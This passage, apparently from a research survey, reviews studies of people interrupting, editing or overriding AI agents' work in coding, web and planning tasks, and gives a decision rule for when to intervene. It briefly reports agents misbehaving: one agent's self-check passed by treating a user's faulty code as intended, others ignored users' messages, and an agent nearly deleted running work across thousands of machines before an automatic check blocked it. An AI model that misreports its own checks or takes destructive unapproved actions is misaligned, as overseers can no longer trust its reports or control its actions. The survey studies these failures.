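| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The two best models' scores fell by about as much as scores vary between repeated runs. Among the lower-scoring models, how well a model worked alone was a poor guide to how well it handled the user's edits. Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M2.7 scored almost the same when they worked alone, but nearly eight points apart when the user interfered.

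OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI found many of the remaining tasks had tests that rejected correct repairs or required behaviour the task description left unclear. Each model faced the same tests with and without the edits, so the faulty tests affect its two scores more than the difference between them.

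SWE-Touch measures how well agents recover from bad edits, because the researchers deliberately made the edits wrong. The average loss of 7.7 points is therefore not an estimate of the harm that ordinary edits do. SWE-Touch also doesn't test how agents handle a good edit that needs changes elsewhere.

To pass, the agent also had to overrule a user who insisted on being right. In real work, the user may know something that the tests don't cover, and an agent that always discarded people's code would also do harm. Tan and colleagues recommend training agents on helpful, incomplete and ambiguous edits as well as conflicting ones, so that they don't automatically accept or undo every edit.

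### Was it the message, the interruption or the conflict?

Four of the models also received the messages and the edits separately. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks solved, compared with working alone.

| What the agent received | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Edits only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
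| Both, up to three times | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |
| Both, once | −3.0 | +1.5 | −12.0 | −2.5 |

Messages alone had little effect, while silent edits lowered all four scores. Announcing the edit did not reliably prevent the drop. But the messages defended the edit, so these results don't show how agents would respond to a neutral notice that a file had changed. Each figure comes from one run of the 200 tasks, so a single task is worth half a point and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

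In another control, the simulated user made a compatible edit, which was a small part of the correct fix and not enough to pass the tests. Across seven models, compatible edits changed the success rate by an average of only 0.1 points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points. Agents therefore seem able to cope with a file that changes while they work, as long as the change is consistent with the task. The compatible edits didn't help either, perhaps because they came only after the agent had started changing that part of the code.

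The comparison isn't perfectly even, because agents received the compatible edit once and the conflicting edit up to three times. The last row of the table partly corrects for this. A single conflicting edit lowered the four models' scores by an average of 4.0 points, compared with less than 0.2 for a single compatible edit to the same models' runs. Most of that gap comes from MiniMax M2.7.

### How the repairs failed

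Tan and colleagues audited 526 runs in which a model failed a task when the user edited the code, though it had solved the same task alone. GPT 5.5 labelled each failure twice, independently, and the two labels agreed 93.9 percent of the time. In 63.3 percent of the failures, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9 percent, the agent had replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6 percent, it had corrected only some of the connected parts.

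One task concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. On a site with several databases, a function for renaming a record tried to save the new name to the default database, even when the record was in another. The user's edit made the function stop early whenever the record was outside the default database. GLM 5.1 corrected the faulty line but left the user's edit in place above it, so the program never reached the corrected line for records in other databases, which were the ones the task was about.

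Claude Opus 4.8 rarely failed because it deferred to the user. Only 17.2 percent of its audited failures still contained the conflicting behaviour, and in 37.9 percent it had written a faulty replacement. In one Django task, it mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text an agent reads. It ignored the messages and wrote the right correction, but it never removed the user's code, and the file ended up with three copies of that code. The agent's own check passed because it counted the effect of the user's code as the intended behaviour.

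Models that more often changed or removed the edit in their failed runs tended to lose fewer points overall. But in a separate sample of 90 runs, agents acted against the user's final edit in 64 and still failed in 18 of those. Whether an agent's tests exercised the behaviour that the edit had changed mattered more than how many tests it ran, which made little difference.

### Edits during longer repairs

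Tan and colleagues also used 25 tasks from each of two harder collections, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. The reference repairs change an average of 361 lines in the first and 730 in the second, but the conflicting edits were still only 10 to 13 lines long. The software inserted three different edits, after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the number of steps the same model had taken alone.

On DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 56 to 46 percent and GPT 5.5's from 64 to 56 percent. Neither model's score changed on SWE-Bench Pro, but GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.7 Max each lost about ten points there. The average loss over all nine models was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE average understates the problem because several models solved almost nothing there even when working alone, so their scores could not fall much.

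These figures are less certain than the main results. Each model attempted the 25 tasks twice, so Claude Opus 4.8's ten-point loss is five runs out of 50. On DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost about half as much with three edits as with one. Tan and colleagues suggest that the further edits gave the stronger models clues to where the conflict was, but with so few runs, chance could also explain the smaller loss.

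### New instructions halfway through a web task

A person can also change the request instead of the files. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A language model rewrote each request so that it lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included an unwanted restriction, and then wrote a message correcting the flaw. An agent first carried out the flawed request without interruption. In a second run, it received the correction after 60 percent of the first run's length.

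The table shows how many of the 165 tasks had a different outcome with the message. Each range gives the lowest and highest counts across six models.

| What the message did | Success became failure | Failure became success |
|---|---|---|
| Added a requirement | 1 to 5 | 27 to 70 |
| Revised a requirement | 0 to 2 | 25 to 86 |
| Withdrew a requirement | 5 to 10 | 21 to 41 |

These results mainly show that agents can often use necessary information when it arrives late. They are weaker evidence for interrupting than they appear, because the uninterrupted runs never received the new information, yet the researchers still judged them against the corrected request. An agent that never learns the right date, for example, will usually give the wrong answer however well it works.

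The tasks that an agent solved without the message give a better idea of how often interruption disrupts good work. When the message withdrew a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 6 of the 50 tasks it had solved uninterrupted, and Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of 21. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because an agent does not always get the same result twice.

In one map task, the user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to a university, then named a different starting point partway through. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent updated the form and had the website calculate both routes again.

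Zou and colleagues also tested agents on requests that needed several corrections. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5 percent of the tasks with no messages, 21 percent with one, 36 percent with two and 42 percent with three. Each message supplied more of what the agent needed, so the rise does not show that frequent interruption is harmless. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2 percent with two messages to 20.6 percent with three. Zou and colleagues see this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop was only one task.

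The timing of a single message made a modest difference. The percentages in the table are for a message sent after different proportions of the original run.

| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 56 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 42 |

Opus did best when the messages arrived later, and Sonnet when they arrived earliest. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models can reuse and repair their earlier work, while weaker ones keep relying on outdated assumptions. The evidence for the weaker models is doubtful, because the published table gives identical figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four message times. The results are also a poor guide to late changes in irreversible work, because the researchers meant the messages to add information without invalidating the agent's earlier work.

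### The same requirements at the start or along the way

InterruptBench compares late information with none, whereas *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compares late information with early information. It gave agents 75 programming tasks, with either the full requirements at the start or a brief request from a simulated user who explained the rest in conversation. It used the same tests to measure success in every case.

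This user had two versions, both played by the same model. The cooperative one explained the requirements when the agent asked. The demanding one imitated a common type of programmer in the SWE-chat data, who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and asks for one change at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with each.

| Model | Everything at the start | Cooperative user | Demanding user |
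|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 |

When a second model also played the demanding user, the two strongest agents averaged about 25 and 27 percent, still roughly half of what they scored when given everything at the start. Most of their loss had already appeared with the cooperative user, so repeated revision can explain only part of it. Learning the requirements through conversation seems to have been the larger obstacle.

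Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 classify the causes of 287 failed runs, allowing more than one cause per run. About a third of the labels were for ordinary programming errors and another third for requirements the agent was given but never implemented. About 12 percent were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, so the comparison exaggerates the agents' difficulty.

A small share of the labels described cases where the agent broke work it had already done correctly while carrying out new requests. In one case, the user asked for the program to add new entries to the end of a list if it had no rule for merging them. The agent made that change but later undid it while revising related features, although each request was reasonable on its own.

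### Corrections and newer models

For SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 109 tasks from real programming sessions. Their simulated user spoke only when the agent's progress called for it. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 percent of the tasks and needed an average of 1.38 corrections, counting a gentle hint as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 solved 40 percent and needed 2.17. Across seven models, higher success was closely associated with fewer corrections.

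This doesn't mean that corrections lower success, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. But people working with weaker agents will have more reason to step in, and SWE-Touch suggests that many of those agents are also worse at recovering when the person is wrong. The simulated users were fairly realistic. When people compared a simulated conversation with the real one, they mistook the simulated one for the real one 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the simulated users could not interrupt an agent during its turn or edit its files.

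*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested models with users who could be vague or blame the wrong part of the program. The models included Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra, which are newer than those in SWE-Touch. On 50 repairs, the study compared these users with one who was always clear and right about the cause. A repair scored 1 if it took one turn, less for each further turn, and 0 if the agent hadn't finished after five. With the less reliable users, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for GPT-6-Astra, from 0.63 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash and from 0.69 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 5, but rose from 0.43 to 0.47 for Kimi-K3.

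Further messages usually helped. On the full set of 72 tasks, GPT-6-Astra had solved 12.5 percent after one turn and 81.9 percent after eight. The simulated user based its messages partly on the latest test results, so each message could direct the agent to a remaining fault. UserSWE has no comparison in which the agent keeps working for the same time without those messages. Its users also never edit the files, so a mistaken suggestion affects the program only if the agent acts on it, whereas a mistaken edit in SWE-Touch changes the program immediately.

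## When does stepping in help, and how can a person decide?

In several studies, a little help made agents far more successful, mostly when the person had information the agent lacked or could see that it was stuck. Overriding a system that usually decides better than the person tends to make results worse. In a long task, even a person who is right about one step has to consider whether the later steps will still work after the change.

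### Studies in which help worked

Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, tested a browser tool that lets a person and an agent share a task. The agent shows its next action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can reject the action, do a few steps by hand and return control. Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 web tasks, with these success rates:

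| Model behind the agent | Agent alone | Agent with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model | 4% | 81% |

People without an agent succeeded 89 percent of the time. People working with GPT-4o did better by less than two tasks out of 27, but their gain over the agent alone is much too large to be chance. They took only 15 percent of the steps, often stepping in because the agent was repeating an invalid action or had clicked on something obviously wrong. The software adds the person's actions to the agent's history, so the agent has a record of what changed while it was paused. With the weaker model, the pair did worse than people alone, even though the person took nearly half the steps.

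Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system, asks its user for help when it gets stuck. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports that the agent alone completed 30.3 percent of 162 research and web tasks. It completed 51.9 percent with a simulated user that had a written solution plan for each task, and 42.6 percent with one that had no plan but ran on a stronger model. The agent asked the first user for help in 10 percent of tasks and the second in 4.3 percent.

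Besides answering questions, the simulated users commented on the plan before the run and gave the final answer themselves if the agent had none. The informed user supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks. Some of the gain was therefore the user's own work. The simulated users also never interrupted a run uninvited. When 12 real people tried the system, many changed the plan during the run, with mixed results. One complained that the agent had "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

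In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent can edit a shared document at any time, and the software notifies the agent of each change. Ninety-nine people worked with an agent in 150 sessions. The joint results beat those of an agent working alone in 86 percent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for surveys of related research. The agent working alone received only the opening request, so the advantage may come largely from what people told the other agent about their wishes.

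Collaboration could also do harm in a simulated version with a limit of 30 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet working alone delivered a travel plan in 99 percent of runs, and those plans had an average quality of 0.58 out of 1. With a simulated person, it delivered a plan in only 68 percent of runs, with an average quality of 0.65. If undelivered plans count as zero, the overall average fell from 0.57 to 0.44. Across the simulated tasks, agents failed most often because they ignored the person's messages. A version of the agent that first considered whether to act, reply or wait delivered a plan in 94 percent of runs and raised the overall average to 0.64.

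*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent whose plan and files users can edit at any moment, but Yang and Weng ran all their experiments without human intervention, so their results don't show whether intervening helps.

### What happens when nobody steps in

Leaving an agent alone can also do harm. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of document editing in 52 professional fields. Each test pairs an instruction with its reverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per spending category, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference from the original counts as damage.

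After ten such round trips, or 20 instructions, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had damaged about 25 percent of the content on average. The average over all 19 models was 50 percent. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved nearly everything. The three best models all have stronger successors now, and progress was already fast before those came out. GPT-4o preserved 15 percent of the content, and the tested version of GPT 5.4, which is 16 months newer, preserved 72 percent.

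About 80 percent of the total loss came from round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points, though 62 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no such drop. Someone who compared the document with its previous version after each instruction, and restored that version after a large loss, could therefore prevent much of the harm without correcting anything by hand. This is an inference, since nobody checked the documents during the experiment. The errors triggered no warning, so a person who waited for one would have missed them.

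### Overriding a system that is usually right

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI, and in creating content.

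Researchers have found a similar pattern in businesses. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied planners who adjusted a computer's sales forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because planners made them when they had real information, such as news of a promotion. Small adjustments often made the forecasts worse. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override the software that decided what to stock. The overrides lowered profits on average but helped with products whose sales were still growing.

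These studies mostly concern single decisions. A worse forecast for one product does not usually harm the forecast for another, so the losses come from bad edits and provide little evidence about interaction loss. The studies do show that people often override a system when it is right.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and took over when they disliked what it was doing. Their action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the person and the task. The study rated each action by the best outcome still possible after it, so its figures also leave out interaction loss.

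### A rule for deciding

A person who disagrees with one step of a plan can weigh six quantities:

- p is the chance that the disputed step is wrong.
- g is the gain from fixing it if it is wrong.
- h is the harm of replacing it if it was right.
- q is the chance that a later step fails because nobody adapted it to the edit.
- d is the loss if that happens.
- c is the cost of the person's time and attention.

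On average, editing is better than leaving the agent alone when

pg − (1 − p)h − qd − c > 0.

The first two terms measure the effect of the edit itself, assuming the rest of the plan fits it. The third, qd, is the expected interaction loss. All values must be in the same unit, such as money or hours of work.

Suppose the person is 60 percent sure that the step is wrong, with g = 10, h = 5, q = 0.3, d = 20 and c = 1. The sum is

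6 − 2 − 6 − 1 = −3,

so the person should not make the edit on its own, even though the step is probably wrong. If q falls to 0.05, the sum becomes

6 − 2 − 1 − 1 = +2,

and the edit is worth making. Telling the agent what has changed, so that it can adapt the later steps, may be enough to lower q. With these numbers, that is worth doing if it takes less than two units of extra effort, because the alternative is to leave the agent alone.

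The rule can also show how sure the person needs to be. Rearranged, it says to edit when

p > (h + qd + c)/(g + h).

In the example, p has to be above 80 percent when q is 0.3, but only above 47 percent when q is 0.05. The people correcting the robot succeeded 52 to 70 percent of the time, which is between these two thresholds. At these invented stakes, corrections this reliable would be worth making if later steps fail 5 percent of the time, but not if they fail 30 percent of the time. If later steps never fail and stepping in takes no attention, the threshold is h/(g + h), the same one Horvitz used for his calendar assistant.

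The rule covers one edit, after which the agent carries on alone. Several edits can affect one another, so their separate values can't just be added together. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, met this problem when they trained a program to override an agent. At 1,036 points in simulated tasks, they copied the situation, tried each permitted type of action and let the agent finish alone. The program learned from the results which type of action was best at each point, but each result measured the effect of only one override. The researchers then tried five rules for how long the program should stay in charge. Only one still had a positive effect when they reweighted the results by type of task. That rule returned control to the agent for good once the program had proposed the same type of action three times in a row.

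An organisation that uses the same agent for many similar tasks can measure the effect of stepping in. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of about 50 tasks, with and without the intervention. In their trial on simulated household chores, the agent alone failed 89 percent of the time. Intervening rescued about 12 percent of those failures and spoiled about 56 percent of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent alone fails more than 82 percent of its tasks (56/(12 + 56)). This agent failed slightly more often than that, so they predicted a small improvement, which proved correct. The estimate was rough because the agent alone succeeds at only about five tasks in 50, too few to show precisely how often intervening spoils a success.

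### Signs a person can look for

Few people can put a number on q while an agent is running, but they can often see which way it points.

| What the person notices | Effect on the rule | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| An error message, a failed test or the same action over and over | Raises p | Editing |
| A fact or preference that the agent doesn't have | Raises p and g | Editing |
| No later step uses the result | Lowers q | Editing |
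| The step looks unusual, but nothing specific is wrong | Keeps p low | Leaving alone |
| The result will be easy to correct at the end | Lowers g | Leaving alone |
| Later steps have already used the result | Raises q | Leaving alone, unless the agent can redo those steps |
| The next action may do serious damage that nobody can undo | Makes a mistake very costly | Stopping |
| The stakes are high and nobody knows what relies on the step | Leaves q and d unknown | Stopping |

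A visible error is a useful sign that stepping in may help, but correcting it does not guarantee a good result. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, automatic feedback on its errors and up to three retries. On questions about a text passage, this rescued 76.9 percent of the failures that had left an error signal and 1.3 percent of the others. Nearly all of the rescued answers had failed only because they were in the wrong format.

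Spreadsheet tasks were harder to rescue. The model fixed about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook, because other parts were still wrong. A person who clears an error message in a long task should therefore also check the finished result. Some serious mistakes leave no signal. In another of the study's tasks, the agent made a payment even though its precondition was not met, and the software accepted it.

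### When people interrupt in practice

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, free the agent from a loop, deal with pages it couldn't operate and add preferences they hadn't mentioned. One person asked for toothpaste and thought about the brand only after seeing what the agent chose. Some people stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo, especially if an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

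People also differed in whether they returned control after stepping in. One group stepped in early and briefly, then returned control, while another stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. Taking over for good avoids interaction loss because the agent carries out no later steps, but the person must then do the remaining work. Only people who return control need to consider what the agent will do next.

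Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, but also give it more freedom. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, new users let it act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Someone who approves each action can object before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

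None of these rates measures whether the interruptions helped. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from about 400,000 sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 percent of novices' sessions ended in confirmed success, compared with 15 percent of experts'. The comparison allowed for differences in the type and value of the work. Experts may be better at recognising which step is wrong, which would raise p for their edits. But a model judged each person's expertise from the conversation, partly by how often the person corrected the agent, so the two measures are not fully independent.

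People seem to examine plans much more critically than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans they saw but only 3 percent of requests to carry out an action. Most of those actions were probably harmless, but in a controlled test where 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests. In the decision rule, c is therefore not constant, because each request uses up some of the attention a person needs for the next one.

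### Stopping to prevent a rare catastrophe

Stopping an agent usually costs something, such as lost work or a delay, and most of the time nothing terrible would have happened anyway. It can still be the right choice. Let s be the cost of a stop, L the loss in a catastrophe and k the chance that the stop prevents one. Stopping is better than leaving the agent alone when

kL > s.

Suppose stopping an agent does 4 units of harm, a catastrophe would do 1,000, and each stop has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing one. Two hundred stops would do 800 units of harm and prevent one catastrophe on average, for a net benefit of 200. The other 199 stops will look like mistakes afterwards, so a manager who judges staff by how many of their stops turned out to be necessary will teach them to stop the agent too rarely.

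This reasoning doesn't justify stopping an agent for every disaster someone can imagine. In the example, the chance that stopping prevents a disaster must be above 0.4 percent. The stop must also come in time, and s has to include any harm from leaving the work half finished.

Stopping an agent does less harm overall if people reserve it for the few actions that need it. Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in its autonomy study appeared irreversible. Software can help identify these actions. Claude Code's automatic check blocked the dangerous command in the test 89 percent of the time. Inside Anthropic, the same check stopped an agent that was about to shut down programs across about two thousand units of a computing system and delete running work that was using hundreds of processors. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

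Delaying one action often does less harm than stopping the whole task. In the shop, the manager could have reopened ordering and delayed only the erasure until someone had compared the two databases. The 800 orders would still have been missing from the new database, but someone could have copied them from the old one.

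## How can an agent work out what an override would break?

If an agent has a record of what each step needs and changes, it can try an override on a copy of the plan and list the steps that would fail. Planners for two Mars rovers had software of this kind from 2004. Language-model agents seldom keep such a record, so they must infer the dependencies from unstructured text. In a 2026 test on short business plans, they made fewer mistakes when they reworked the whole plan than when they relied on dependencies extracted by a model.

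### A procedure, tried on the shop

An agent could check a proposed edit like this:

1. Record each step's preconditions, effects, duration and use of resources.
2. Apply the edit to a copy of the plan.
3. Follow the causal links forward from everything the edit changes.
4. List every later step whose conditions no longer hold.
5. Search for the smallest additional change that makes all the conditions hold again.

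The record for the shop's move to a new database might look like this. The agent made the count before step 1, but the count has its own row because the check relies on it.

| Step | What must be true | What the step does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the records | Nothing | Gives the agent a total for the old database | None |
| 1. Block new orders | Nothing | Stops orders reaching the old database | None |
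| 2. Copy the records | The new disk has enough space | Fills the new database | 30 minutes |
| 3. Check the copy | The old database has taken no orders since the latest count and copy | Confirms that the copy is complete | None |
| 4. Switch databases | The old database has taken no orders since the latest copy | Sends new orders to the new database | None |
| 5. Reopen ordering | The shop uses the new database | Lets customers order | None |
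| 6. Erase the old database | The old database has taken no orders since the latest copy | Destroys the old records | None |

The manager proposes to reopen ordering at minute ten. In the copy of the plan, orders now reach the old database after the copying has begun. This breaks the condition for the check, the switch and the erasure, so the agent flags all three. It does not flag step 5 because that step's condition still holds, even though ordering will already be open.

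The agent would flag nothing if it recorded only what makes a step possible, because all six commands can still run. It also has to record what makes a step safe.

The agent then looks for a repair that keeps the manager's edit:

| Additional change | Steps still flagged |
|---|---|
| Cancel the erasure | Check and switch |
| Copy the new orders just before the check, with ordering open | All three, because 40 more orders arrive during the minute of copying |
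| Block ordering for that minute, copy the new orders and count again | None |

The last row is the catch-up copy. Cancelling all three flagged steps would also clear the list, but the move would never happen, so the agent needs to know which goals a repair must preserve. It also needs a way to decide which repair is smallest, such as by the number of steps changed or the sales lost. Trying every combination of changes works for a plan this short, but n possible changes have 2ⁿ combinations, so long plans need a more selective search.

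### Checking the timing

Causal links contain no durations, so the agent needs another test for deadlines. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, describe one for simple temporal networks, in which every constraint is a bound on the time between two events. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the times of two events, a constraint has the form

a ≤ Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b,

which is the same as two upper limits, Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b and Xᵢ − Xⱼ ≤ −a.

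An agent can draw each upper limit on the time between two events as an arrow from one to the other, with the limit as its length. Adding the lengths along a chain of arrows gives an upper limit on the time between the two ends. If the chain returns to where it began, that time is zero, so the lengths must add up to zero or more. A loop with a total below zero, called a negative cycle, would require an event to happen before itself, so no schedule can satisfy it. If there is no negative cycle, some schedule satisfies every constraint.

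Take the earlier case of the supplier's program, which updates the stock levels at minute 45, and suppose that the check and the switch take time after all. The constraints on three events are:

- The copying ends at minute 30 at the earliest.
- The check ends at least 5 minutes after the copying.
- The switch ends at least 4 minutes after the check, and by minute 45.

The loop runs from the start to the end of the switch, then back through the check and the copying. Its total is

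45 − 4 − 5 − 30 = 6,

so the plan has six minutes to spare. Now the manager slows the copying down, and it ends at minute 40 at the earliest. The total becomes

45 − 4 − 5 − 40 = −4.

No schedule works any more, because the switch, two steps after the copying, can't meet its deadline. The copying still ends before minute 45, and neither it nor the check has a deadline of its own. The total also measures the shortfall, because saving four minutes anywhere in the loop, or moving the supplier's update to minute 49, would make the plan work again.

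A computer can run this test quickly even on a large network. It gets harder when a constraint offers a choice, for example when a backup must run either before the copying or after it. Each option gives a different simple network, so k such choices can produce up to 2ᵏ networks to test.

### How MAPGEN handled changes to the rovers' plans

NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars in January 2004. Each day the operations team planned the next day's activities for both, and scientists deliberately asked for more observations than the rovers had the energy and time to make. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the software that helped a human planner fit the requests together.

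MAPGEN stored the timing of a plan as a simple temporal network. It showed the planner one exact schedule but kept the whole range of times at which each activity could happen. When the planner dragged an activity to a new time, MAPGEN kept it within that range. It then moved any dependent activities, choosing the valid schedule closest to the previous one. This kept the other activities consistent with the planner's change, but only under the recorded constraints.

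Some limits came from MAPGEN's own arbitrary choices. For instance, a rover must not move its arm while driving, so MAPGEN had to choose which activity came first. When the human planner moved one of them in an ordinary move, MAPGEN kept that order and shifted the other activity along. If the planner wanted to swap the two, a "super-move" suspended such orderings until the move was complete.

MAPGEN could also build a whole day's plan by itself. These plans contained nearly as many observations as possible, but planners rarely used this function. They had to defend the plan at an approval meeting, and a plan the software had built in one go was hard to explain, so they preferred to add a few requests at a time.

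Bresina and colleagues are frank about the shortcomings:

- MAPGEN explained a conflict by listing the constraints that caused it. During planning, the list could contain hundreds of constraints, so only the developers used it. The researchers later found ways to shorten such lists about tenfold.
- Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes apart, but they could not ask for them to be as far apart as possible.
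- Planners could not work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule, or protect part of a plan from automatic changes.
- MAPGEN could not answer questions about trade-offs, such as what to remove to make room for another image.

These lessons come from operating the rovers, without a controlled comparison, so they do not show how many errors MAPGEN prevented. Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reports that MAPGEN was still producing both rovers' plans after more than two years, and that its lessons influenced the planning system for NASA's next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

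### "If you insist on A, you lose B"

Researchers have since worked on the trade-off questions that MAPGEN could not answer. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) look for minimal unsolvable goal subsets. These are sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable.

In one test problem, a rover has a limited budget and three goals: analyse some soil, analyse a rock and take a detailed image. There are two minimal conflict sets, {soil, image} and {rock, image}. If someone asks why the plan leaves out the image, the agent can answer that taking it would mean giving up both analyses. In general, if two sets of goals, A and B, together form a minimal conflict set, every plan that achieves all of A must miss at least one goal in B.

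Eifler and colleagues' answer holds for every possible plan, so it lists only what the person has to give up to include the image. Comparing the old plan with one new plan that includes the image would be simpler, but the two plans might also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the image.

Whether goals conflict depends on the resources available. In another example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three, while with 16 units it can deliver them all.

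The shop also has a minimal conflict set, with three members:

- Ordering stays open during the main copying.
- The agent copies the database only once.
- No order goes missing from the new database.

Any two are possible together. A manager who insists on open ordering must therefore accept a second copy or lose orders.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, also compute minimal correction sets, the smallest groups of goals that someone could drop to make the rest achievable. A correction set must contain at least one goal from every conflict set. For the rover, the choices are {image} and {soil, rock}. In the shop, dropping any one of the three wishes is enough, and the single copy is the easiest to give up because the catch-up copy involves only ten sales.

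Finding every conflict set can take a long time. One of Eifler and colleagues' methods starts with all the goals, uses a planning program to check whether they are achievable together, and removes one goal at a time until they are. In the worst case, the number of planning problems doubles with each added goal. The researchers gave their methods 30 minutes for each of 1,517 test tasks. With a quarter of the budget needed to achieve every goal, the best method found every conflict set in 1,026 tasks. With three quarters of it, the best method did so in only 580, because there were more possible plans to search.

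An agent facing an override only needs to find the conflicts that involve the proposed change, which is easier than finding every conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) focuses on these conflicts when a person revises a plan step by step. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, 2020) presents faster algorithms that also handle requirements about the order in which things happen, such as never erasing a database before copying it.

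All these methods need a formal description of the task. Fouilhé and colleagues had a language model translate people's questions into the planner's terms and translate the answers back, while the planner worked out the conflicts. The model correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91 of 100 sampled questions. People who could ask in their own words found the explanations more helpful than people who chose from fixed questions, but their plans were not significantly better. The language model did not have to write the formal description, and writing it is the harder part for an agent whose plan is only text.

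### Recovering dependencies from text

In 2024, language models were poor at finding dependencies even in recipes. Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *CaT-BENCH*, asked whether one cooking step had to come before another. Two measures matter in such tests. Precision is the share of the reported dependencies that are real, and recall is the share of the real ones that the model reports. The F1 score combines them:

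F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best model scored 0.59 without examples in its instructions, and no method scored above 0.73. The models reported dependencies too readily, perhaps because they treated the order of two steps as evidence that the second depended on the first.

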